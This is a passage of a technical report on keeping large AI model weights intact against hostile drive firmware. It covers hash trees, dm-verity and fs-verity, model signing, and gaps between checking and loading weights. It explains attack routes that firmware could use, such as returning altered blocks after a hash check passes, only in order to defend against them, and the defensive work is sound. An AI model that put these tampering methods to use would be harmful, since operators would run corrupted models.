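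The attack on ZFS is harder while the file system is in use, because the host has the current root and probably many pointer blocks in memory, so switching to an altered chain would cause a mismatch. At the next restart, however, the host reads the root from the drive again. Mirroring also makes the attack harder, since the host may read a pointer block from one drive and the data from another. The design of these file systems allows the attack, but the firmware demonstrations described earlier altered individual blocks or programs, not whole chains of checksums.

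The Linux feature fs-verity builds a hash tree over a read-only file and checks every read against it. According to the kernel documentation, this by itself detects only accidental corruption. To protect against an attacker, the host must either get the root hash from somewhere other than the drive or authenticate it with a key or signature.

### Drives that hash their own data

Some manufacturers want to move integrity checks from the host into the drive. Vyas and Mesnier (2023) presented one such design, from Solidigm and Intel Labs, in *Hardware Accelerated Data Integrity Check on a CSD*. A CSD, or computational storage drive, can process data as well as store it.

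In this design, the host sends a special read command with a list of block addresses. The drive reads those blocks from flash into its buffer, where a hardware circuit computes a CRC or a SHA-256 hash. The drive returns the result with its completion message and discards the buffered data. A storage server then compares the hash with the expected one.

Proponents of having drives compute the checks argue that this saves host processor time, memory and PCI Express bandwidth when checking large amounts of data. The host needs only the result, and the transfer alone takes about a minute for a one-terabyte file over a four-lane PCI Express 5.0 connection. Drives can hash their own contents in parallel, so checking capacity grows with each drive. Vyas and Mesnier report that a prototype scaled linearly as they added drives, though some of their performance figures come from modelling. Molgaard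 and Shadley make a similar case for AI and cloud data centres in *Simplifying Data Integrity Checks Using Computational Storage in NVMe® Devices*.

These are good reasons when the task is a routine scan of stored data. A server with dozens of drives could check for decayed files every night without slowing other work. The design can also let the server compare the hashes itself without giving the drive the expected one, which a Verify command does not allow.

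A hash computed by the drive doesn't protect against the drive itself, because the firmware could return a stored hash, as in the earlier example. Vyas and Mesnier also describe the check as decoupled from the data transfer, so it doesn't cover the copy that a program later loads. Relying on drive-side hashing would leave the least trusted component as the only one that checks the weights. This approach may especially appeal to operators who load weights directly from a drive into GPU memory.

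### The Linux dispute over checksum offload

Linux developers argued over a similar idea in 2025. In *Btrfs checksum offload* (2025), Joshi of Samsung proposed an option that would turn off btrfs's own data checksums and set PRACT to 1, so that the drive would generate and check protection information instead.

Btrfs never overwrites its checksum tree in place, so each update causes extra writes. In Joshi's test, a program wrote 120 gigabytes in random 4-kilobyte pieces, bypassing the page cache. Ordinary btrfs sent 186 gigabytes to the drive, while the modified version sent 129, which means less wear on the flash. The modified version also handled 172,000 operations per second, up from 144,000.

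Busch suggested that having the drive compute the checksum has another benefit, because a program can then keep changing the data until it leaves the host. When the host computes the checksum, it has to keep the data from changing until the drive has received it, or the checksum will no longer match. But letting the drive compute it weakens integrity protection, because the drive would compute a valid checksum for data that a memory fault had damaged before it reached the drive.

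Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, objected that this defeats the purpose of a data checksum, which is to avoid trusting the drive. Writing as hch in *File system checksum offload* (2025), he called the approach the "trust me, bro" of data integrity. He conceded that it would work fairly well in practice, since drives that support protection information tend to have good internal checks. In the earlier discussion, he had pointed out that setting PRACT to 1 makes the drive behave as if it had no protection information.

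Busch asked what errors a host checksum would catch on a PCI Express link, which has its own error detection. Hellwig answered that the unprotected stretch also includes the host's drivers and the path inside the drive up to the circuit that adds the protection information. The faulty M.I.T. gateway described earlier corrupted data in the same kind of gap. Hellwig added that the most common CRC for protection information is much weaker than btrfs's default checksum.

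Qu (2025), of the Linux company SUSE, raised practical objections to the btrfs patch. The measured gain came from turning off btrfs's checksums, which users who trust their hardware can already do. Every drive in the file system would also need the new feature, which could make it hard to move data to another drive. Qu saw no reason to choose between btrfs's checksums and the drive's, since the drive's add protection with little extra work for the host.

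Joshi did not dispute the main point. He wrote that he was not claiming better protection and that "any offload is about trusting someone else with the job". He argued that the existing settings were too coarse because they apply to a whole drive and cannot treat a file system's data and metadata differently. Hellwig then asked which failures the change would protect against, and later called the word "offload" misleading.

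The developers on both sides later worked on a design that keeps the computation on the host. In *Advancing Data Integrity in Linux*, Gupta, Hellwig, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have the file system generate and verify the protection information. In btrfs, this replaces the checksum tree. They report 26% better performance, 58% less use of the host's processor and 52% fewer writes to the device. XFS, another widely used Linux file system, gains checksums for file data for the first time.

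Another reason for the change, given by Hellwig (2026) in *support file system generated / verified integrity information v2*, is that a file system that detects an integrity error directly can read another copy. In his tests, reads of 4-kilobyte blocks were up to 15% faster than with the older block-layer checks. In April, Brauner (2026), in *vfs integrity*, asked for the XFS work to go into version 7.1 of the Linux kernel.

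This closes the gap that Hellwig complained about, but a malicious drive can still recompute the CRC. The btrfs version may also be worse at catching lost writes than the checksum tree it replaces. Protection information is stored beside the data, so after a lost write the old block would still match its old guard and reference tag.

### Evidence from self-encrypting drives

The best evidence on how well manufacturers implement security functions in drive firmware concerns encryption. Meijer and van Gastel (*Self-encrypting deception*, 2019) reverse-engineered the firmware of solid-state drives from three manufacturers, which together made roughly 60% of the drives sold between 2014 and 2018. On many models, someone with physical access could recover all the data without the password.

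Self-encrypting drives encrypt everything with an internal key and are supposed to make that key unobtainable without the user's password. One flaw that researchers list is a key that doesn't depend on the password. The firmware checks the password before unlocking the data, but the drive already holds everything needed to decrypt them, so an attacker who controls the firmware can skip the check. Another problem can arise when a user first sets a password. The drive may write a protected copy of the key to a new location in flash memory and leave the old, unprotected copy in place.

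A flawed drive can look the same as a secure one from the outside, because it accepts the right password and refuses wrong ones. Meijer and van Gastel note that the compliance tests for Opal, the main standard for such drives, examine only how a drive responds to sequences of commands. Those tests could not show whether the password protected the key. The standard also required a complicated set of features without providing a reference design, which the researchers thought was a likely cause of the mistakes.

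Microsoft's BitLocker made the consequences worse because, by default, it turned off its own encryption when a drive advertised hardware encryption. Many users therefore relied on the drive's encryption without knowing it. An operator who stops hashing on the host because a drive advertises integrity checks would be making a similar decision.

The researchers told most of the manufacturers in early 2018 and published their findings that November. The manufacturers confirmed the problems and released or began developing firmware updates for models they still supported. In September 2019, Microsoft changed BitLocker's default to software encryption for newly encrypted drives. This moved encryption back to the host, so it no longer depended on each manufacturer's firmware.

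The study shows that serious flaws in a drive's security functions can persist for years across several manufacturers while the drives appear to work correctly. It doesn't show how often integrity checks fail or how common malicious firmware is, because it covered confidentiality and carelessly designed drives.

### What device checks do well

Flash memory depends on the error correction inside the drive. Without it, an error rate of one bit in a thousand would leave about 33 wrong bits in a 4-kilobyte block and eight billion in a one-terabyte weight file.

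Errors that get past a drive's checks are much rarer, but they matter in a large fleet. At the average rate Bairavasundaram and colleagues found, an operator with 10,000 such disks would expect about 25 of them to return corrupted data over 41 months.

Operators therefore have good reason to keep protection information enabled, run regular scans and replace drives that report errors. A reported error usually deserves attention even if the drive is suspect, because an attacker who controls the firmware has little to gain from drawing attention to it, unless the goal is to make the data unavailable.

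## How can the host check each block without trusting the drive?

The host can hash each block itself and compare the result with a value that the drive cannot change. For a 140-gigabyte weight file, a plain list of block hashes would take up about 1.1 gigabytes, and the host would need all of it from a trusted source. With a hash tree, the host needs only the 32-byte root hash from a trusted source, and the rest of the tree can stay on the untrusted drive.

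### Building the tree

The Linux kernel documentation sets out the construction that fs-verity uses. It recommends 4,096-byte blocks and SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long, so 128 hashes fit in one block. A program builds the tree in four steps:

1. Split the file into 4,096-byte data blocks, fill out the last one with zeros, and hash each block.
2. Pack the hashes, in order, into 4,096-byte hash blocks.
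3. Hash each of these hash blocks and pack the results into a new, smaller level. Repeat until a level has only one block, the root block.
4. Hash the root block. The result is the root hash.

For 140 gigabytes of weights, this gives four levels of hash blocks:

| Level | Calculation, rounded up | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| 1 | 34,179,688 ÷ 128 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
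| 2 | 267,029 ÷ 128 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| 3 | 2,087 ÷ 128 | 17 | 70 KB |
| 4 (root block) | 17 ÷ 128 | 1 | 4 KB |

The tree has 269,134 hash blocks and takes up 1.10 gigabytes, or about 0.8% of the size of the weights. The proportion is nearly the same for any large file, because each level is 1/128 the size of the one below, so the tree adds 1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + …, or 1/127 of the file's size.

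Two different files can have the same root hash. The root hash of a one-block file is the hash of that block, so a 4,096-byte file with the same contents as the root block above would have the same root hash as the whole model. To distinguish such files, fs-verity hashes the root hash together with the file's size and the tree's settings, and uses the result as the file's digest.

### Checking one block

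Suppose a program needs data block 20,000,100, counting from zero, which is about 82 gigabytes into the file. Dividing by 128 gives 156,250 with a remainder of 100, so the block's hash is entry 100 in level-1 block 156,250. Repeating the division gives the rest of the path:

1. Hash data block 20,000,100 and compare the result with entry 100 in level-1 block 156,250.
2. Hash that level-1 block and compare with entry 90 in level-2 block 1,220.
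3. Hash that level-2 block and compare with entry 68 in level-3 block 9.
4. Hash that level-3 block and compare with entry 9 in the root block.
5. Hash the root block and compare with the root hash that the host already holds.

The first such read fetches five blocks, or 20 kilobytes, to verify 4 kilobytes of data. Later reads fetch fewer blocks because Linux records which hash blocks it has verified and checks up the tree only as far as the nearest one. When a program reads the file from start to end, the level-1 block is already verified 127 times out of 128. Random reads are slower, but levels 2 to 4 take up less than 9 megabytes, and once they are in memory, a random read needs at most one extra block.

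Without a stored tree, the host would have to hash all 140 gigabytes to check a single block against the root hash. Partial checks are useful when several servers share a model, because a server that loads one eighth of the weights can verify just the 17.5 gigabytes it reads. With an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, it would have to read all 140 gigabytes.

### Why an altered block fails the check

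B₀ is the genuine data block, B₁ to B₄ are the hash blocks on its path, and the root hash is r = H(B₄), where H is SHA-256. To try to make the host accept a different data block, B₀′, the firmware can also return arbitrary hash blocks, B₁′ to B₄′, because the drive stores the tree too.

The host accepts the path only if H(B₄′) equals r, which is H(B₄). Unless the attacker has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, B₄′ must be the genuine root block. That block contains the hash of B₃, so the same argument applies to B₃′, and then to each block down to B₀′. An altered data block can therefore pass only if there is a collision somewhere on the path, and having the entire tree doesn't help the attacker find one.

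ZFS has a similar chain of hashes, but the attack described earlier works against it because the drive also supplies the root. A hash tree withstands this attack if the host gets r from a source that the drive doesn't control.

If the host checks each block every time it comes from the drive, the attacker also gains nothing by choosing when to return altered data. An altered program returned on the first read, as in the eNVMe demonstration, would fail the check. The firmware can still withhold data or return nonsense, so a hash tree doesn't guarantee availability.

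### What Linux offers

Linux has three features that check data block by block. Two of them, dm-verity and dm-integrity, present a virtual drive on top of the real one, so file systems and programs don't need to be changed to use them. The third, fs-verity, works inside the file system on individual files.

| Feature | What it checks | When | If a check fails | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
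| dm-verity | every block of a read-only volume | each read from the drive, by default | a read error, or optionally a restart | data already in memory |
| fs-verity | the contents of one read-only file | each time data enter the page cache | a read error, or a signal that normally ends the program | data already in memory; file names and permissions; other files |
| dm-integrity with a CRC | each sector of a writable volume | each read from the drive | a read error | any deliberate change |
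| dm-integrity with a keyed tag | each sector of a writable volume | each read from the drive | a read error | data already in memory; old sectors returned with their old tags |

#### dm-verity

An operator prepares a volume for dm-verity once, in a step that writes the hash tree and prints the root hash. The operator has to supply that root hash to open the volume later. This works well for finished weights, since nobody needs to change them. dm-verity sits below the file system, so it also covers directories, file names and the records of where each file's blocks are.

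Some settings weaken the protection. With the option *check_at_most_once*, the kernel verifies a data block only on the first read. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that this catches tampering while the volume was offline but misses tampering during use. Firmware could return the genuine block on the first read and an altered one after that. This matters most on servers with too little memory to cache the whole file, because they read the same blocks from the drive repeatedly. The *ignore_corruption* option logs a bad block but still passes it to the program.

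An operator can also store error-correction data so that the kernel can rebuild a damaged block. The kernel then checks the rebuilt block against its hash. A wrong repair fails this check, so the correction data can come from the untrusted drive too.

#### fs-verity

Weights often sit on an ordinary writable file system beside files that change, and fs-verity is designed for this case. When a program enables fs-verity for a file, the file system builds the tree, stores it on the drive and makes the file's contents permanently read-only. The program can then retrieve the file's digest immediately, even for a 140-gigabyte file. The kernel checks the weights against this digest only when they are later read, and the program still has to compare the digest with the approved one.

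If the drive altered the file while saving it, enabling fs-verity builds a valid hash tree for the altered copy. A developer can make the change detectable by computing the digest on a trusted machine and putting it in the signed manifest, since a server with an altered copy will compute a different digest. Linux can't import a tree built elsewhere, so each server has to hash the whole file once at installation.

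The fs-verity documentation names malicious disk firmware as a threat that fs-verity addresses. The kernel verifies data again each time it reads the data into memory, so firmware can't change a file unnoticed while the file is in use. This claim rests on the hash tree argument above rather than on tests against hostile firmware.

A program that reads a bad block with an ordinary read call gets an error. If the program has mapped the file into memory, as some model loaders do, it gets a signal that normally terminates it. An operator might therefore see a crash and have to check the kernel's log to learn that a hash didn't match.

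An attacker could also replace a protected file with an unprotected one of the same name, so the loading program must refuse any file without the expected digest. Because fs-verity doesn't support reads that bypass the page cache, Linux turns them into ordinary reads. This probably rules out sending the weights straight from the drive to the GPU.

#### dm-integrity

Checkpoints and other changing data need a writable volume. dm-integrity provides one and stores a separate tag for each sector, its unit of reading and writing, which can be up to 4,096 bytes. The tag can be a CRC, which detects only accidental corruption, or an HMAC, a type of MAC built from a hash function. dm-integrity can also store tags from dm-crypt, the Linux disk encryption feature, which then provides both secrecy and authenticity.

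*Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018), a paper on dm-integrity, calculates that a 32-byte tag on every 4,096-byte sector takes up 0.78% of the drive, almost exactly the space a hash tree needs. The larger drawback is slower writes. A crash between writing a sector and writing its tag would leave a mismatch, so dm-integrity normally writes both to a journal first, which halves write throughput according to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page. An inline mode instead puts the tags in the metadata area that some drives provide with each block.

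Brož and colleagues also timed a compilation of the Linux kernel on a desktop computer with a solid-state drive. It took 1,344 seconds with encryption and HMAC-SHA256 tags and 1,356 seconds on the bare drive, a difference well within the variation between runs. Compiling software mostly uses the processor, so this test is of little help in predicting how quickly a server could load weights from a protected volume.

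A host that uses dm-integrity can end up authenticating an attacker's changes. The kernel can recalculate the tags on a volume, and it records its progress on the drive. An attacker could alter some data and reset the progress marker to zero, and the kernel would then compute valid tags for the altered data with its own secret key. For this reason, Linux disables recalculation by default on volumes with HMAC keys. Bitmap mode, a faster alternative to the journal, also recalculates tags after a crash, for regions marked in a bitmap on the drive, so it seems a poor choice for anyone who distrusts the drive.

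### What separate tags miss

A keyed tag still matches when the firmware returns an old block with its old tag. Brož and colleagues say that their design doesn't detect this replay, and that no design can without a trusted store separate from the drive.

Suppose a training run overwrites one 140-gigabyte checkpoint with another, but the drive's firmware keeps both versions of every block. The firmware can return either version of each of the 34,179,688 blocks, which gives 2 to the power of 34,179,688 combinations, all with valid tags. The training run produced only two of these, and the rest are mixtures of old and new blocks.

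A hash tree built over the new checkpoint would reject every other combination of blocks. The old checkpoint would pass only if the host still accepted its root hash, so the host needs a way to know which root is current. dm-verity and fs-verity trees are also read-only. A writable tree has to update hashes at every level after each change and stay consistent through a crash.

With separate tags, the host also can't detect that a block has been moved unless each tag covers the block's address. Brož and colleagues cover the address by authenticating the sector number along with the encrypted data.

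If two drives share a key, sector 9 from one could replace sector 9 on the other, even if the HMAC covers the sector's address. The *fix_hmac* option prevents this by mixing a random value, different for each volume, into the HMAC.

Brož and colleagues considered a different attacker, one who gets hold of a drive for a while and returns it. Their threat model excludes attacks while the volume is unlocked. Hostile firmware that acts during normal use still can't forge a tag if it can't get the key, but it has much more old data to replay. It can record every version of every sector, whereas someone who copies the drive twice has only two versions of each.

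### Where the root hash comes from

The root hash must be trusted because, according to the dm-verity documentation, "there is no other authenticity beyond this point". If the root hash is stored unsigned on the same drive as the weights, the drive's firmware can replace both it and the hash tree, as in the attack on ZFS, and every later check will pass.

#### A signature

A developer can sign the root hash, and the host can check the signature with a public key it already trusts. The signed root hash can then stay on the drive, since the firmware can't sign a replacement. The public key must come from outside the drive, or the check has the same flaw as the Phison S11's firmware signatures.

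Linux can check such a signature when it opens a dm-verity volume. According to a message quoted by Broz (2019) in *[RFC PATCH v5 1/1] Add dm verity root hash pkcs7 sig validation*, one purpose is to protect volumes opened after the computer has started, when secure startup no longer authenticates the root hash. A server would usually open a volume of model weights after startup.

By default, the kernel looks for the public key among those built into it. Linux 7.0, released in 2026, added a separate set of keys for dm-verity, as recorded in *Merge tag 'for-7.0/dm-changes'*. Brauner explains in *dm-verity* that systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, could use this set to add keys during startup that are valid only for dm-verity volumes. An operator could therefore trust a model developer's key for weights without trusting it for other software. The kernel doesn't use the new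 set until the system has closed it to further additions.

The kernel can also check fs-verity signatures, but its documentation urges great care with this feature. The feature doesn't force every file to have fs-verity enabled, and if the system trusts a key for one file, it trusts that key for all files. The documentation suggests that a trusted program can often check the signature itself instead.

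A valid signature also doesn't show that the drive has supplied the right model. If a developer has signed several models, the firmware could return one in place of another. The operator should therefore configure the host to check for a specific root hash, or for a specific model name and version in the signed manifest.

#### The kernel command line

The boot loader passes the kernel a line of settings at startup, which is a natural place for the root hash of the operating system's own volume. But the boot loader often reads these settings from the same drive, so the host should trust them only if something has verified them first. The dm-verity documentation also mentions starting the computer from a known-good device such as a USB drive or CD, though a USB drive has its own firmware.

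*[RFC PATCH v2 4/4] init* (Curtin, July 2026) is a request for comments that proposes a similar setting for fs-verity. The setting would apply to computers that start from an operating system image stored as a file on a writable, and therefore untrusted, file system. It would specify the image's digest, and startup would fail if the file didn't match.

#### Measured boot

With measured boot, each stage of startup hashes the next stage and records the hash in protected hardware before running it. If the startup files or command line contain the root hash, changing the root hash changes the record, so another machine that knows the expected record can detect the substitution. Measurement alone doesn't stop a computer from starting with the wrong root hash, so something has to compare the record with the expected one and act on a mismatch.

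### Faster hashing in recent kernels

Operators are more likely to leave these checks on if the checks don't slow down loading. An ordinary SHA-256 hash has to process a file from start to end because each step depends on the last. A hash tree hashes each data block separately, so several processor cores can work at once. If one core hashes 2 gigabytes per second, it needs 70 seconds for the 140-gigabyte file, while 16 cores sharing the work evenly need about 4.4 seconds.

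Recent Linux versions also use this independence within a single core, which alternates between two blocks so that it can work on one while waiting for a result from the other. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 0/4] Optimize dm-verity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing*, reports that this raises hashing throughput by up to 98% on Intel and AMD processors and 70% on ARM ones. The gain for complete reads is smaller. For fs-verity, Biggers (2025), in *fsverity*, put it at roughly 35% for data not already in memory, but said that the measurement varied a lot. The change reached fs-verity in Linux 6.18 and dm-verity in 6.19.

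The pull request *[GIT PULL] fsverity updates for 7.0* (Biggers, 2026) includes Linux 7.0 changes by Hellwig that start fetching hash blocks when the host requests the data. This should shorten the wait for hash blocks, although the announcement gives no measurements. fs-verity currently works on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems. *[GIT PULL 13/16 for v7.2] vfs iomap* (Brauner, June 2026) contains groundwork submitted for adding XFS.

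### What the host still has to trust

If the root hash is trustworthy, the operator can leave the drive, its firmware and any RAID card out of the trusted computing base. The host's kernel, processor and memory remain in it, because the kernel does the hashing and comparing. If the kernel came from the suspect drive, it needs a separate check to confirm that it is genuine.

The kernel code can have bugs. The 7.0 changes included a fix to make btrfs refuse to shorten files protected by fs-verity. In August 2026, Biggers fixed a function that gives a file's digest to BPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the kernel. According to the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/fs/verity, branch v7.2.2* (2026), the function silently cut off part of the digest if the program hadn't set aside enough space. A program that compared only the remaining part would make a weaker check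 than its author intended.

A hostile drive can also try to exploit bugs in the file system. fs-verity checks the contents of protected files but not the directories and records that the file system reads to find them, so the drive's firmware could return malformed records designed to take over the kernel. dm-verity protects better against this attack because it checks those records before the file system uses them.

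Linux doesn't hash a block again while it stays in the page cache, so memory must keep the data intact after the check. The IOMMU must confine the drive to its assigned buffers and withdraw its access to each buffer before the kernel hashes the block there. If the drive kept its access, it could deliver the genuine block, wait for it to pass the check, and then change it in memory.

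## Is the model that passed its hash check the model that gets loaded?

The loaded model may differ from the one that passed the check. Operators usually check a model with one program and load it with another, so the host reads the file twice. If the second read goes back to the drive, the drive can return altered blocks that were never hashed. Linux features such as dm-verity avoid this by checking each block whenever it comes from the drive, but the standard tools for verifying a downloaded model check the files only once.

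### Two reads of one file

Suppose a server holds the approved 140-gigabyte weight file W, whose hash is h, on a drive that also stores an altered version, W′. A typical startup script has three steps:

1. A hashing program reads all of W, computes its SHA-256 hash and compares the result with h from a signed manifest.
2. The hashes match, so the program exits and frees its memory.
3. The model server opens the file by name and reads the weights.

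Step 1 verifies only the bytes that the hashing program received. In step 3, the drive can return blocks of W′, much as the eNVMe device returned two versions of a program on successive reads. The host sees the same file name, size and date both times.

Some common precautions work against other attackers but not against a malicious drive. Keeping the file open from the check until loading prevents someone on the host from putting a different file under the same name, but reads from the open file can still go to the drive. Loading immediately after the check gives an intruder on the host less time to change the file, but the drive's firmware already has both versions and can return either one immediately.

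### When the page cache closes the gap

Sometimes the model server loads the file without reading the drive again. On a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory, Linux can keep the whole file in the page cache after the hashing program has read it. The model server then receives the blocks that passed the check.

This protection is a side effect of a feature meant for speed. The kernel may drop any page that the host has only read, because the drive is supposed to hold an identical copy, but a suspect drive may not.

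| Situation | Where the model server's data come from |
|---|---|
| The file fits in memory and loading follows the check | usually the page cache |
| The file is larger than memory | mostly or entirely the drive |
| Other programs needed memory after the check | the drive, for any pages the kernel dropped |
| The server restarted after the check | the drive |
| The model server uses direct I/O, which bypasses the page cache | the drive, even if the cache holds a verified copy |
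| A different machine made the check | the drive or the network |

With 64 gigabytes of memory, the model server must read at least 76 of the 140 gigabytes from the drive again, and probably more. Hashing from start to end leaves mostly the end of the file in the cache, and loading from the start can then push out those pages before the server reaches them.

Memory mapping makes the second read harder to notice. A program that maps a file can use its contents as if they were already in memory, and the kernel fetches each page from the drive when the program first accesses it. The program could hash the mapped weights and then use them without making another read call. But if the kernel drops a page in between, it fetches that page from the drive again when the program next accesses it. NVIDIA's *Overview Guide* to GPUDirect Storage describes a similar case on a GPU, where accessing mapped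 data that is not in GPU memory causes a transfer from storage.

A server that copies mapped weights to the GPU once is exposed only until the copy finishes, while one that runs the model on the host's processor directly from the mapping is exposed for as long as the model runs. If the server has enough memory for the whole file, the program can prevent this exposure by locking the pages in memory before it hashes them.

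The cache gives no protection when the hash check runs on one machine and the model is loaded on another. An organisation might verify a new model on one machine, copy it to shared storage and let a hundred GPU servers load it from there. Each server's first read goes to the shared storage, which could return altered blocks to just one of them.

### Hashing a private copy

The simplest remedy is to read the data once, hash it in memory and load the model from the same memory. However, the drive must not be able to change that memory after the hash is computed.

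The kernel should revoke the drive's access to a buffer before anything uses the data, but Linux can delay this and revoke access to many buffers at once to save time. During that short delay, the drive may still be able to overwrite a block that the host has already hashed. Without an IOMMU, the drive can do so at any time.

The host can prevent this by copying the block to memory that the drive has never had permission to access, then hashing the copy and loading from it. Hashing the buffer before copying it would leave the same gap. If the drive changes the buffer during copying, the copy may mix genuine and altered data, but its hash then won't match. The method still needs a working IOMMU, because without one the drive can access the copy too.

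An ordinary read call already copies the data from the page cache to the program's own buffer. A program that hashes this buffer and loads the model from it is therefore protected, with little extra overhead, against the drive changing the data after the check. Direct I/O and memory mapping save time by skipping this copy. With direct I/O, the drive writes straight into the program's buffer, and with mapping, the program uses the pages the drive wrote to.

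The host can check and load a model larger than its memory. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes, so a 140-gigabyte model would have seven files. The host can read one file at a time, check its hash and copy it from the same memory to the GPU before reading the next. With a single large file, it can hash each piece just before sending it to the GPU, and start the model only if the final hash matches.

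That last approach is safe only if the loading program treats the data as plain numbers until the check is complete. Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit some model file formats to run their own code. If that code runs during loading, it runs before the hash check can reject the file.

### What a model signature covers

A growing number of developers sign their models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a model-signing format, and its Sigstore project provides tools. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing program, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

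The program hashes every file in the model's folder, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest and signs the manifest. A separate file, normally called *model.sig*, holds the manifest, the signature and the certificate or public key needed to check the signature. Because the signature covers the full list, an attacker can't combine weights from one signed version with settings from another. Red Hat cites this as an advantage over signing each file separately.

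The developer can sign with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which they log in through an identity provider such as GitHub and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key. Sigstore also records the event in a public log. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) explains that customers must decide whether they trust the signer's identity before they check the signature. If a script accepted any valid identity, an attacker could sign W′ under their own name.

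Verification is usually a separate step after the download. IBM tells users of its Granite models to make sure the download is complete, then run a command on the local folder, specifying the expected IBM identity. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives similar instructions for the models in its NGC Catalog, which it has signed since March 2025. The command reads the files, compares their hashes with the manifest, checks the signature and prints "Verification succeeded". The model server then has to read the files again.

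Red Hat demonstrates the check by deleting a settings file from a signed model and running the command again, and verification fails. This shows that the command detects a changed folder, but it doesn't test a drive that returns different data to different programs. NVIDIA says that customers can verify a model "at the point of use", but its published command checks files on disk, and the weights that the GPU uses may come from a later read. If the server restarts a week after a successful check, its cache is empty, so it reads every block from the drive again, and the earlier check doesn't cover those reads.

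The signing program also reads the files from a drive, so a developer with a suspect drive could sign W′ by mistake. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so the signature can't reveal changes made earlier. As with any reference hash, the developer should compute the hashes before saving the weights to the drive.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks signatures on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. Automating the check makes it harder to forget. But any check that finishes before the model server starts leaves the same gap between checking and loading if the server then reads the files itself.

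The signature format does not require a model server to read each file once to check it and again to load it. According to Red Hat, the signing library can hash data in memory as well as files on disk. The server could therefore read each file into private memory, hash that copy, compare the hash with the signed manifest and build the model from the same copy.

### Weights that go straight to the GPU

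This method cannot be used when data move directly from the drive to the GPU, because they never enter host memory. GPUDirect Storage relies on a file mode called O_DIRECT for these transfers, and NVIDIA's *O_DIRECT Requirements Guide* states that data "cannot use O_DIRECT if it must be processed in the CPU". The guide lists checksums among the features that can force data through host memory, along with data journaling, compression, deduplication and erasure coding.

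An operator could hash the file on the host and then load it by direct transfer, but the transfer bypasses the page cache, so it would always read the file from the drive a second time.

It can also be hard to tell which route the data will take. Older versions of NVIDIA's software used the direct route only if the program opened the file in O_DIRECT mode. Since version 12.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, the software can also use it for files opened without that mode, if the transfer meets size and alignment rules. When the direct route isn't available, a compatibility mode can send the data through host memory. The same program may therefore use different routes on two servers with different drivers or file systems.

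AMD has a similar system, hipFile. According to AMD's *Limitations*, almost any extra software layer between the file system and the drive, such as an encrypted volume or parity RAID, makes hipFile fall back to copying through host memory. The page doesn't mention dm-verity, but the general rule appears to cover it. If so, an operator who puts weights on a dm-verity volume would lose the speed of direct transfer but keep the host's check.

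### Hashing on the GPU

NVIDIA's rule allows a checksum on the GPU because the data can still travel directly. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory. The system divides them into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a hash tree. It then checks the developer's signature on the final hash. One version first copies the model's scattered layers into a contiguous region of memory, which doubles the memory needed. Another hashes the layers in place and needs only 54 megabytes extra for the largest model tested.

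Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry is up to 269 times faster than a program running on the host's processor. They measured this on GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, using the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to compute, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times faster on the same GPU and up to 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

The host program in this comparison hashed the model sequentially, although the test machine had 64 processor cores, so some of the speedup probably comes from using a hash tree, which the host could also use. By the earlier estimate, 16 cores could hash 140 gigabytes in about 4.4 seconds. The strongest reason to hash on the GPU is that it checks the copy of the weights that will be used, even after a direct transfer.

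The experiments don't fully establish this benefit. GPUDirect Storage ran only in compatibility mode, so the data still passed through host memory. GPT2-XL, at less than 9 gigabytes, is also far smaller than the models that most need fast loading.

Sentry's threat model covers tampering before the weights reach GPU memory, including on the user's own storage, but not later changes. If a drive can still write to GPU memory after a direct transfer, it could change the weights after they are hashed, just as it could in a host buffer. A private copy would help here too, but only if the model runs from that copy. Sentry's copying version appears to hash the copy but run the model from the original.

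*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a more ambitious design from Intel Labs. The design would combine hashing on the GPU with Intel TDX, a processor feature that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the host's software. A planned extension, TDX Connect, would bring the GPU inside the protected area. The machine could then produce a signed report that the check had run inside the protected area. According to the paper, hashing on the GPU works on existing hardware, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification both depend on TDX Connect.

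| | Sentry | Intel Labs framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | the user's computer and verification software, the GPU, the system that links keys to developers | the TDX processor, the GPU's computing units, the future TDX Connect link, the system that links keys to developers |
| Not trusted | model-sharing sites, networks, the user's storage | storage, networks, the host's operating system, the software that runs virtual machines |
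| Available without future hardware | hashing and signature checks on NVIDIA GPUs | hashing on the GPU, without hardware attestation |

The Intel design is meant to remove the gap between checking a model on the host and running it on the GPU, but its example code still has that gap. The code reads the model file and sends its bytes to the GPU for hashing. It then calls PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to load the model from the same file path. PyTorch reads the file again and puts the model in host memory first, so the model does not use the bytes that were hashed on the GPU.

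The code also marks the model as verified as soon as it has computed a hash, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. It is an illustration, so these flaws don't rule out the design, but they show how easily a program, even one written to prevent this, can check one copy and use another.

### Spot checks

Hashing a large file takes time, so an operator might check only a random sample of blocks. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the blocks, each sample has a probability of 1 − f of missing the change. The probability that c samples find at least one altered block is therefore:

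P = 1 − (1 − f)ᶜ

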